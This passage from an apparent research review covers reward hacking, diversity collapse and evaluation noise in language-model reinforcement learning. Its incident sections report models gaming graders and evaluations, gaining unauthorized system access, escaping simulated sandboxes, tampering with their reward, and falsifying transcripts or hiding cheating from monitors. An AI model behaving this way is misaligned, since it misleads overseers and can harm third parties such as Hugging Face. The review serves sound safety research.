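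When they trained only on problems with no successes among the eight responses, pass@256 on harder benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. These updates can only make the sampled wrong responses less likely, since there are no right ones to reinforce. (They require a fixed penalty for failure, because GRPO's advantages would all be zero.) Chen and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), builds on this result by giving most weight to problems with few or no successes. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method:

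| Benchmark | Pass@1, untrained | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, untrained | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG also uses a smaller reward for success, which earlier work found to preserve variety, so the choice of problems doesn't account for the whole difference. The AIME gain is three problems out of 30.

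Pass@256 can also overstate what a model is able to solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model with more varied outputs has more chances to be right by luck, so some of the decline in pass@256 after training may be a loss of lucky answers. If the developer wants valid derivations, those answers were errors that the grader accepted.

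### Hacking with and without collapse

Collapse and hacking can occur together or separately. In this table, the bottom row judges responses by their final answers:

| | Variety falls | Variety is preserved |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | Majority-vote training on DAPO (Shafayat and colleagues) | Partial case: Llama-3.2-3B on eight MATH problems (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*) |
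| **No sign of hacking** | REINFORCE on MATH (Chen and colleagues) | BBG on MATH (Chen and colleagues) |

The DAPO case is the SRT collapse described earlier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that the collapsed model had very high token entropy, although its final answer hardly changed from problem to problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives two examples from majority-vote training on science questions. On one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a mechanics problem, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. In both cases, all sampled responses agreed on 0, so that answer earned full reward.

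Answer entropy on a single problem can't distinguish a collapsed model from one that always answers correctly. Telling them apart requires comparing answers across problems, because a collapsed model gives the same answer to different problems.

The Llama case is a partial example of reward hacking because the training labels were correct. Many of the model's right answers came with reasoning that did not support them, which counts as hacking only if the developer wants valid reasoning. The model's benchmark accuracy also rose, so this was not hacking in the strict sense.

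### Three possible causal links

Collapse could promote hacking by removing correct alternatives, leaving a hack as the only accepted response in more groups. But collapse onto one correct method can reduce hacking. In an invented example for the softmax model, one hack starts at a probability of 0.10, correct responses total 0.20, and a single rejected response has the rest. If the correct responses all use one method, the hack's share of accepted responses falls from 0.33 to 0.13 by the time acceptance reaches 0.95. If they are split equally among four methods, each method is rarer than the hack, and the hack's share rises to 0.53. The example gives every method its own logit, whereas in a language model, training on one correct method may make others more likely because they share parameters.

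Hacking could instead cause collapse, by favouring one template that earns reward on every prompt. The SRT run fits this explanation, but the reward, accuracy and distance from the starting model all changed sharply at about the same time, so it is unclear from the run whether hacking or collapse came first. The effect also requires a single hack that works across many prompts, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's study of incomplete unit tests were varied. In the REINFORCE runs, variety fell without any hacking.

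The third possibility is that diversity loss and reward hacking both result from reinforcing common responses. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* explains both this way for majority-vote reward. With an external verifier, reinforcement can also concentrate the model on one accepted response, but reward hacking requires the verifier to accept errors. This explanation fits the table best because it allows diversity to collapse even when the reward is correct.

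The explanations also predict different results when developers prevent diversity collapse. If collapse causes the wrong answers, preventing it should raise accuracy. If collapse and the wrong answers have a common cause, the majority answer may still be wrong even when the model keeps producing other answers.

### Why exploration can't correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study this question for a single problem with n possible answers. They define exploration as any term in the reward or loss that keeps the policy spread over many answers. In their simplest model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls all answers towards equal probability. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

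ż_i = p_i(p_i − S) + c(1/n − p_i)

where p_i is the answer's probability, S = Σp_j² is the average agreement and c is the strength of exploration.

If one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, training comes to rest when all answers are equally likely or when

c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

As M rises from 1/n, the right-hand side rises from 1/n to a peak of n/(4(n − 1)) at M = 1/2, then falls towards zero. For three or more answers, these two values separate three regimes:

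- **c below 1/n:** one answer almost always takes over, and it is the one that was most likely at the start.
- **c between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)):** the policy can settle on one leading answer or on equal probabilities, depending on where it starts.
- **c above n/(4(n − 1)):** every policy moves towards equal probabilities.

With ten answers, the boundaries are at c = 0.10 and c = 0.28. At c = 0.05, the leading answer settles at a probability of 0.95. At c = 0.20, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If the other answers are equally likely, an answer that starts at 0.40 takes over, but one that starts at 0.20 does not. Less exploration is therefore enough to prevent collapse early in training, before one answer has a large lead.

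These formulas apply to the agreement reward. For majority votes among 16 samples with ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77, so developers can't reuse a setting from one reward for the other.

Exploration of this kind can keep the right answer among the samples, but it can't change which answer is most likely, because it treats all answers alike. Suppose a wrong answer starts out more likely than the right one. To overtake it, the right answer would first have to become equally likely. But two equally likely answers receive identical updates, so they would stay equally likely from then on.

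This argument applies to one problem at a time, and updates from other problems can break the symmetry. When Hwang and Hwang trained a model on multiple-choice questions, some collapsed questions switched to a different leading letter.

They also tested exploration on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by majority vote with eight responses per problem, and added a bonus for rare answers equal to minus the logarithm of the answer's share of the group. When seven responses agree and one differs, the odd one's bonus is larger by log 7, or about 1.95, but it misses the majority reward of 1. A coefficient above 1/1.95 = 0.51 should therefore favour the rare answer and prevent collapse. At a coefficient of 0.6, the results after 200 steps were:

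| Training | Problems collapsed onto one answer | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66–79% | 0.481 | 0.561 |
| Majority vote with bonus | 0–2% | 0.365 | 0.710 |

The bonus only worked when added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Near collapse this standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies the reward for agreeing. A bonus added afterwards is not magnified, so it needs a coefficient two to three times as large.

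Preventing the collapse in diversity kept more correct answers among the samples, but a typical response was no more accurate than with ordinary majority-vote training. This is evidence against the idea that collapse itself makes answers wrong, at least in this setting. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 responses, accuracy was 0.569 with the bonus used to prevent collapse, 0.526 without it, and 0.603 for the untrained model. The experiment used one small model and departed from standard majority-vote training in several ways, so the numbers may not carry over to other setups.

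Correcting a wrong majority requires some information about which answers are right. Gai and colleagues get this from a verifier, and give extra reward to rare solutions only if it accepts them. They report that this improves both pass@1 and pass@k over ordinary GRPO, with gains of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024.

Their analysis assumes a correct verifier. If the verifier accepted some hacks, rare hacks would earn the extra reward too, so encouraging variety among accepted responses could make them more common. Under their KL-penalized objective, a bonus half as strong as the penalty replaces the ratio between the probabilities of any two accepted responses with its square root. If a problem has one correct solution and one hack, a hack with 1% of the probability on accepted responses would rise to 9%, while one with 80% would fall to 67%.

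### Varied responses and sound reasoning

A higher pass@32 shows that more right answers remain among the samples, but it doesn't show that the reasoning behind them is sound or that the model will do well on new problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that variety alone did not predict which models generalized. In runs on eight MATH problems with correct labels, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum training reward by step 55, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so by step 302. At those steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 10.8 points for Llama and 29.7 for Qwen, even though Llama's responses were more varied.

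According to a language model judge, Llama's reasoning supported its right answers much less often than Qwen's did. The researchers conclude that Llama had largely memorized the answers. When they measured variety only among responses whose reasoning supported the answer, Llama's advantage disappeared. In all three subject areas they tested, the model with the most variety of this kind also generalized best.

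The comparison of raw variety depends on an unusual score, which groups 16 responses by approach and measures how evenly they are spread over the approaches that appear. Responses split equally between two approaches score the maximum of 1, while responses spread over eight approaches used 6, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times score 0.76. Llama's higher score may therefore mean that it used its approaches more evenly, without using more of them.

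The same researchers also replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose at nearly the same rate no matter how many labels they replaced, which suggests that it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. Its benchmark results worsened once half or more of the labels were wrong. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels.

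What a model learns before reinforcement learning also matters. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. With the full traces, the model's reasoning supported its answers more often, its reward levelled off later, and it generalized better when trained on only eight problems or rewarded by majority vote. To generalize from wrong labels, it also needed extra pretraining on mathematical text. The researchers see this as evidence that sound reasoning drives generalization, but the full traces also contained nearly four times as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sound reasoning.

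## Reports from the training and testing of frontier models

The training experiments described so far used open models small enough for researchers to train under several different rewards. Evidence about frontier models, the most capable models of their time, comes mainly from the companies that train them and from outside organizations that test them.

A developer can watch hacks become more common during training. A model's parameters stay fixed during a test, so cheating there shows what the model already tends to do, but not how it developed that tendency. Many test reports also count failed attempts, which are not accepted errors. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answers to the BrowseComp benchmark. Only two succeeded, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute concerned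 with risks from advanced AI.

### Hacking in Anthropic's training runs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases from its own reinforcement learning. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traces this to other training environments (tasks with their software and reward rules) whose prompts did mention one. The model also kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned this behaviour.

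Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had also tended to reward hack, and Anthropic noticed only late in its training. The company then built monitoring tools, which grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and each flagged environment needed a human decision. Anthropic writes that reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

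In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. This figure counts environments instead of responses and includes tasks that were merely broken, so it does not measure the share of responses that hacked the reward. It may also miss some loopholes, because Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some flawed environments as false alarms and that its automated checks had missed others.

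Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in a fraction of its runs. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites OpenAI research from 2025 for the related risk that penalizing visible signs of hacking teaches models to conceal it.

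### Effects beyond the hacked tasks

The 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, linked hacking in production training to wider misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Deng and colleagues cite it among studies in which a rare hack emerged and training quickly amplified it.

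In August 2026, Anthropic reported a further experiment in which its researchers deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments with known loopholes. Models had hacked some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had judged the rest to be hackable. The researchers then tested the model in simulated scenarios, in which another language model produced the results of its actions. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated company systems and tampered with its own reward function. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader rewarded this.

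Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model as it was before this training and on several of the company's released models. None misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can lead a model to take long sequences of harmful actions to succeed at a task.

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that this training changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of more reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task. Training a second copy on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate them. Khalifa and colleagues did something similar when they removed the hacks from their fine-tuning data and left the rest of the training unchanged.

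The experiment also used only environments with known loopholes, whereas a production mix contains many sound ones. Ordinary gaps in unit tests did almost no visible harm to Zhang's small models. The 80-environment model shows what concentrated exposure to loopholes can do, but not how much exposure is needed to cause it.

Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its training environments contributed to three incidents it disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. This is harder to establish because the tests were misleading. The models were told they had no internet access when they did, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

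In a later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target such behaviour, including a misconfigured security task with no permitted solution.

### Three time horizons from one evaluation

METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

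| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three of the remaining five) if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so it is below 20 hours under the first method and above 20 hours under the other two.

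The methods measure different things. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly if the shortcut had been blocked. Counting it as success measures how well the model obtains a passing score by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

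METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judges that GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also notes that the prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. The prompt's wording also affected cheating in the LeetCode environment.

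### Interest in the scorer during the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had included by mistake.

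The investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The agents could already produce the answers that were supposed to prove success, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the answers would have passed.

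The agents in this incident tried to work out the scoring rule and then planned around their mistaken idea of it, whereas training in the earlier experiments reinforced whatever responses happened to pass. Wang and colleagues argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. The incident fits that description, but it isn't evidence that training caused the behaviour, because the investigation excluded earlier incidents from training and the agents had no honest way to pass an impossible task.

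The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that, in one of its tests, a model tried so persistently to cheat on an accidentally unsolvable task that it triggered a security alert. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every security challenge is solvable before they run it. Evaluators could compare solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks to measure how much of the cheating is due to the faults.

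### Cheating rates across models

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security tasks in which a model must find a hidden string while following set rules. A language model reviewed the full record of each run and flagged actions that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model can miss cases.

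More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI infers that the details of training, including training meant to prevent misbehaviour, strongly affect how often models cheat. That is plausible, but the models came from different developers and differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't identify which part of training matters.

Task difficulty also has a large effect. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when the task was hard enough. The newsletter Secure AI Now reports in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. The 16% figure is close to a hacked share because it covers only runs that appeared to succeed, whereas the 80% figure counts hacking attempts whether or not they worked.

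Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing cheating rates for many models in December 2026. For Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company runs agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. The table combines a rate from the tracker with those in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a news report on its launch:

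| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) highlighted models from Anthropic and OpenAI as having the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is also in that range, but another Gemini model has the highest rate in the table, so one model's rate is a poor guide to the rates of a company's other models.

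The 4.1% for Opus 5.5 also doesn't show that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem seen in Opus 4.6, because Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks and the 80% came from an unusually hard one. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't check what it counted as cheating.

### Who decides what becomes public

Outside evaluators often depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

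OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the Hugging Face report. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. The investigators acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and says it publishes every result, but it also does private evaluations for AI companies.

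Developers have even more control over reports on their own training, because they choose which incidents to disclose. A company that looks harder for hacks will also have more to report. The number of disclosures therefore can't show which company's models hack most. Other researchers can't rerun training in unpublished environments or audit the accepted responses to estimate q.

Without control runs, it is also hard to tell which change reduced a problem. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol after improvements ranging from pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This comparison of the finished models is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how much the new grading contributed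 or how many of the flags involved reward hacking.

Fewer flags could also mean that a model has become better at avoiding detection. In AISI's tests, models often did not mention cheating in their chain of thought, and when asked afterwards they described it as wrong less than half the time. Agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

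METR regards the open cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol as somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. This inference is weak for any tendency that a model hides better than it hides cheating. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade monitoring. It adds that a conventional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

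## Repeated runs: separating hacking from noise

Scores from a single training run can't show how much of a change is due to chance, which makes it hard to identify hacking in the strict sense. Measured correctness goes up and down between checkpoints, so a noisy run will often contain a later checkpoint with higher reward and lower measured correctness even if true correctness never fell.

A measured score can mislead for at least five reasons:

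- A small test set may happen to contain unusually easy or hard problems.
- The same model can score differently on the same problems, because each response involves random draws.
- Training runs that differ only in seed produce different models.
- A developer may report the best of several checkpoints.
- The verifier may reject correct answers.

### Thirty problems with one sample each

Suppose a model with 40% accuracy answers each problem once on a 30-problem test such as AIME 2024. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089, or about 9 points. A model that gets 12 of the 30 right could therefore have a true accuracy from about 22% to 58%.

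Extra samples remove only part of this error. In an invented case, the model solves half of the problems with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1. The variance of 0.24 then consists of 0.09 from differences between problems and 0.15 from the random draws. With k samples per problem, the standard error is

√( (0.09 + 0.15/k) / 30 )

Taking 16 samples per problem lowers the noise in the score from 8.9 to 5.8 points. More samples can't lower it below 5.5 points, because that much comes from the choice of the test's 30 problems.

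Testing two models on the same problems removes much of that remaining error from the comparison. If a second model is 10 points more likely to solve every problem, these are the standard errors in points:

| | One sample per problem | 16 samples per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first model | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Difference, separate problem sets | 12.8 | 8.2 |
| Difference, same problems | 10.2 | 2.5 |

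The 10-point difference is distinguishable from noise only with both pairing and extra samples. Pairing helps less when the gain varies between problems, as it usually does.

Pairing and drawing 16 samples do not remove the variation between seeds, because both compare two finished models. If the true accuracy of repeated runs has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one run of each training method still has a standard error of 7.5 points. Only more training runs can reduce the part of that error that comes from seeds.

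Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score biases that score upward. If ten checkpoints all have the accuracies in the invented case and each is tested with one sample per problem, the best score will be about 11 points too high on average. A developer who takes that checkpoint as the peak will usually see later scores fall, which looks like the start of hacking. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and measuring it on another avoids this bias.

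### How many seeds are enough

The usual formula for the number of runs per method is

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and the z values depend on the accepted rates of false alarms and missed effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, puts the number at about a hundred for a 2-point gain at its own measured variance. It warns that σ must come from independent runs. The spread between test problems, or between steps of one run, answers a different question.

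With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per method, 2-point difference | Runs per method, 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 4 | 1 |
| 3 points | 36 | 2 |
| 5 points | 99 | 4 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic, because a developer needs several runs to find out that σ is small in the first place.

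Published standard deviations across repeated runs range from under 1 point to nearly 7. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models on programming tasks with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can improve a small language model, reports mostly 1 to 3 points but up to 6.9 on code. The spread also depends on the size of the test set. In *SD-Search* (2026), which used five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.0 points on question sets with more than 3,000 items and 2.2 to 2.8 on a set of 125.

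Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of σ. A measured standard deviation of 2 points is compatible with a true value between about 1 and 13.

Some measures vary much less between seeds than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The spread in scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe the researchers tested, yet all three models always reasoned in Greek. A direct measure of hacking may likewise need fewer runs than accuracy. In the LeetCode environment, hacks overtook correct solutions in every run.

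Hacking doesn't always appear so reliably. In *Checking the Checkers*, a model trained against a language model judge collapsed in 5 of 10 seeds, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. At that rate, three seeds would have about a one in eight chance of showing no collapse. More generally, three clean runs are statistically compatible with a hacking risk of up to 71% per run, and eight clean runs with up to 37%.

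### Scores that rise under random or incorrect rewards

A gain that repeats across seeds may still have little to do with what the reward measures. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose under all of these:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
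| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards. The Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 before the incentive to raise it disappears. A token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, so the rule favours what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes writing code as part of its reasoning. The newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that the share of responses with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under random rewards, and that writing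 code correlated with accuracy. This is sharpening, in which training makes the model use an existing strategy more often without teaching it a new one.

If the gain comes from bringing out existing abilities, a different prompt might produce a similar one. The researchers' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. In a critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat good prompting, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

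Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems only with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the circuits inside the model that retrieve memorized answers. However, it partly assumes its conclusion, because it treats questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked.

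*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training data is not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It proposes that random rewards harm accurate models less because these models produce fewer wrong responses that could be reinforced by chance.

### What many seeds reveal about random rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using many more runs than most studies do. A fair coin flip decided each response's reward. They prove that such a reward carries no information about correctness, so training would have the same distribution of outcomes whatever the right answers were.

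They started from 37 checkpoints saved during the original training of OLMo-2 7B, and trained each one eight times with random rewards and four times with true ones. The earliest checkpoints gained almost nothing from either. Later checkpoints improved a lot with true rewards but only slightly with random rewards. Large gains under random rewards appeared only in checkpoints from "mid-training", a late stage that adds curated, task-focused data.

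The first checkpoint from that stage had an accuracy of 13.5%. Eight runs trained from it with random rewards ended at 2.5%, 5%, 16%, 17.5%, 59%, 67.5%, 77% and 77.5%. A researcher with one seed could have reported a gain of 64 points or a loss of 11. The average gain was 26.8 points, but with only eight results this scattered, a standard 95% confidence interval spans about −1 to 54 points. All four runs with true rewards ended between 98.5% and 100%.

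These runs also illustrate two of the other sources of error. Of the 96 random-reward runs that started from mid-training checkpoints, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled test, but only 15 finished at or above that level. Those 15 scores come from a lenient scorer. Under a strict scorer that also required a properly laid out answer line, all 15 runs scored below 50% and 11 scored zero, because the models gave the right numbers in the wrong layout.

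In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the other removed it. They ran 32 seeds of each, all from the same checkpoint with an accuracy of 20.5%, and compared the runs in pairs with the same seed:

| | Instruction kept | Instruction removed | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
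| Average change in points | −3.0 | −0.1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Runs that gained over 10 points | 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Average size of change, up or down | 12.6 | 1.1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Runs that changed by over 10 points | 16 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.009 |

McNemar's test compares the counts using only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Four pairs differed, all in favour of keeping the instruction, and chance alone would produce such a one-sided result with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. A permutation test compares the averages by measuring how often randomly swapping the labels within pairs gives a difference at least as large as the observed one.

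The correction is necessary because Mao and colleagues ran 290 such tests. At a 5% threshold, that many tests could produce about 14 false alarms even if no effects were real. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 290, the next by 289, and so on.

After Holm's correction, the evidence shows that keeping the instruction made training change the model more, for better or worse, but not that it made improvement more likely. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, but the best of 32 runs is a poor guide to a typical one, and the average fell. Mao and colleagues also chose these tests after seeing the results, and Holm's method can't correct for that.

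They interpret the gains as a sign of dormant ability in the starting model. The best support is an experiment that trained two checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards. The reward therefore can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more on average, with 13.7 points against 2.9 on one set of responses and 4.5 against 0.6 on the other.

A rise in score therefore does not show that the model learned the task from the reward. A control run with random rewards, on the same problems and with the same number of seeds, gives a rough estimate of how much the score would have risen anyway.

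### Wrong rejections and noisy verifiers

Wrong rejections don't average out over seeds, because a verifier that rejects a certain kind of correct answer does so in every run. Software tests are one example. SWE-bench Verified grades a model's fixes for real software bugs by running tests on them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. When language models wrote new tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

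A stricter set of tests can thus create false evidence of hacking. Suppose 80% of a model's programs are correct throughout training, but its style drifts, so that the stricter tests reject 5% of correct programs at the start and 20% at the end. Measured correctness then falls from 76% to 64%. If reward rises over the same period, the run appears to show hacking in the strict sense. Zhang found that only about half of the suspect MBPP programs were truly wrong, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

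Verifier errors can also lower accuracy without any hacking. These results, again from *Checking the Checkers*, show how much depends on the model and the kind of error:

- Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors.
- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.
- Replacing correct labels with the model's own wrong answers cost 1.5 points on average when a tenth of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

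Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, try to correct for such errors during training. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, an unbiased estimate of the true reward is

(observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.05 and ρ₁ = 0.15, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.19 and a rejected one gets −0.06. These rewards average to 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. But the formula requires both error rates, and it magnifies noise when the denominator is small. GRPO would cancel the correction when converting rewards into advantages, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after that step.

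Their second method needs only ρ₁, which they estimate during training by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected responses. In a test where the verifier rejected certain formats, this raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With ordinary verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both methods assume that the verifier's error rate depends only on whether a response is correct. In a separate study, the second method failed on labels taken from the model's own wrong answers, even when it was given the true error rate. Neither method has a published test against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

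### How much the onset of hacking varies

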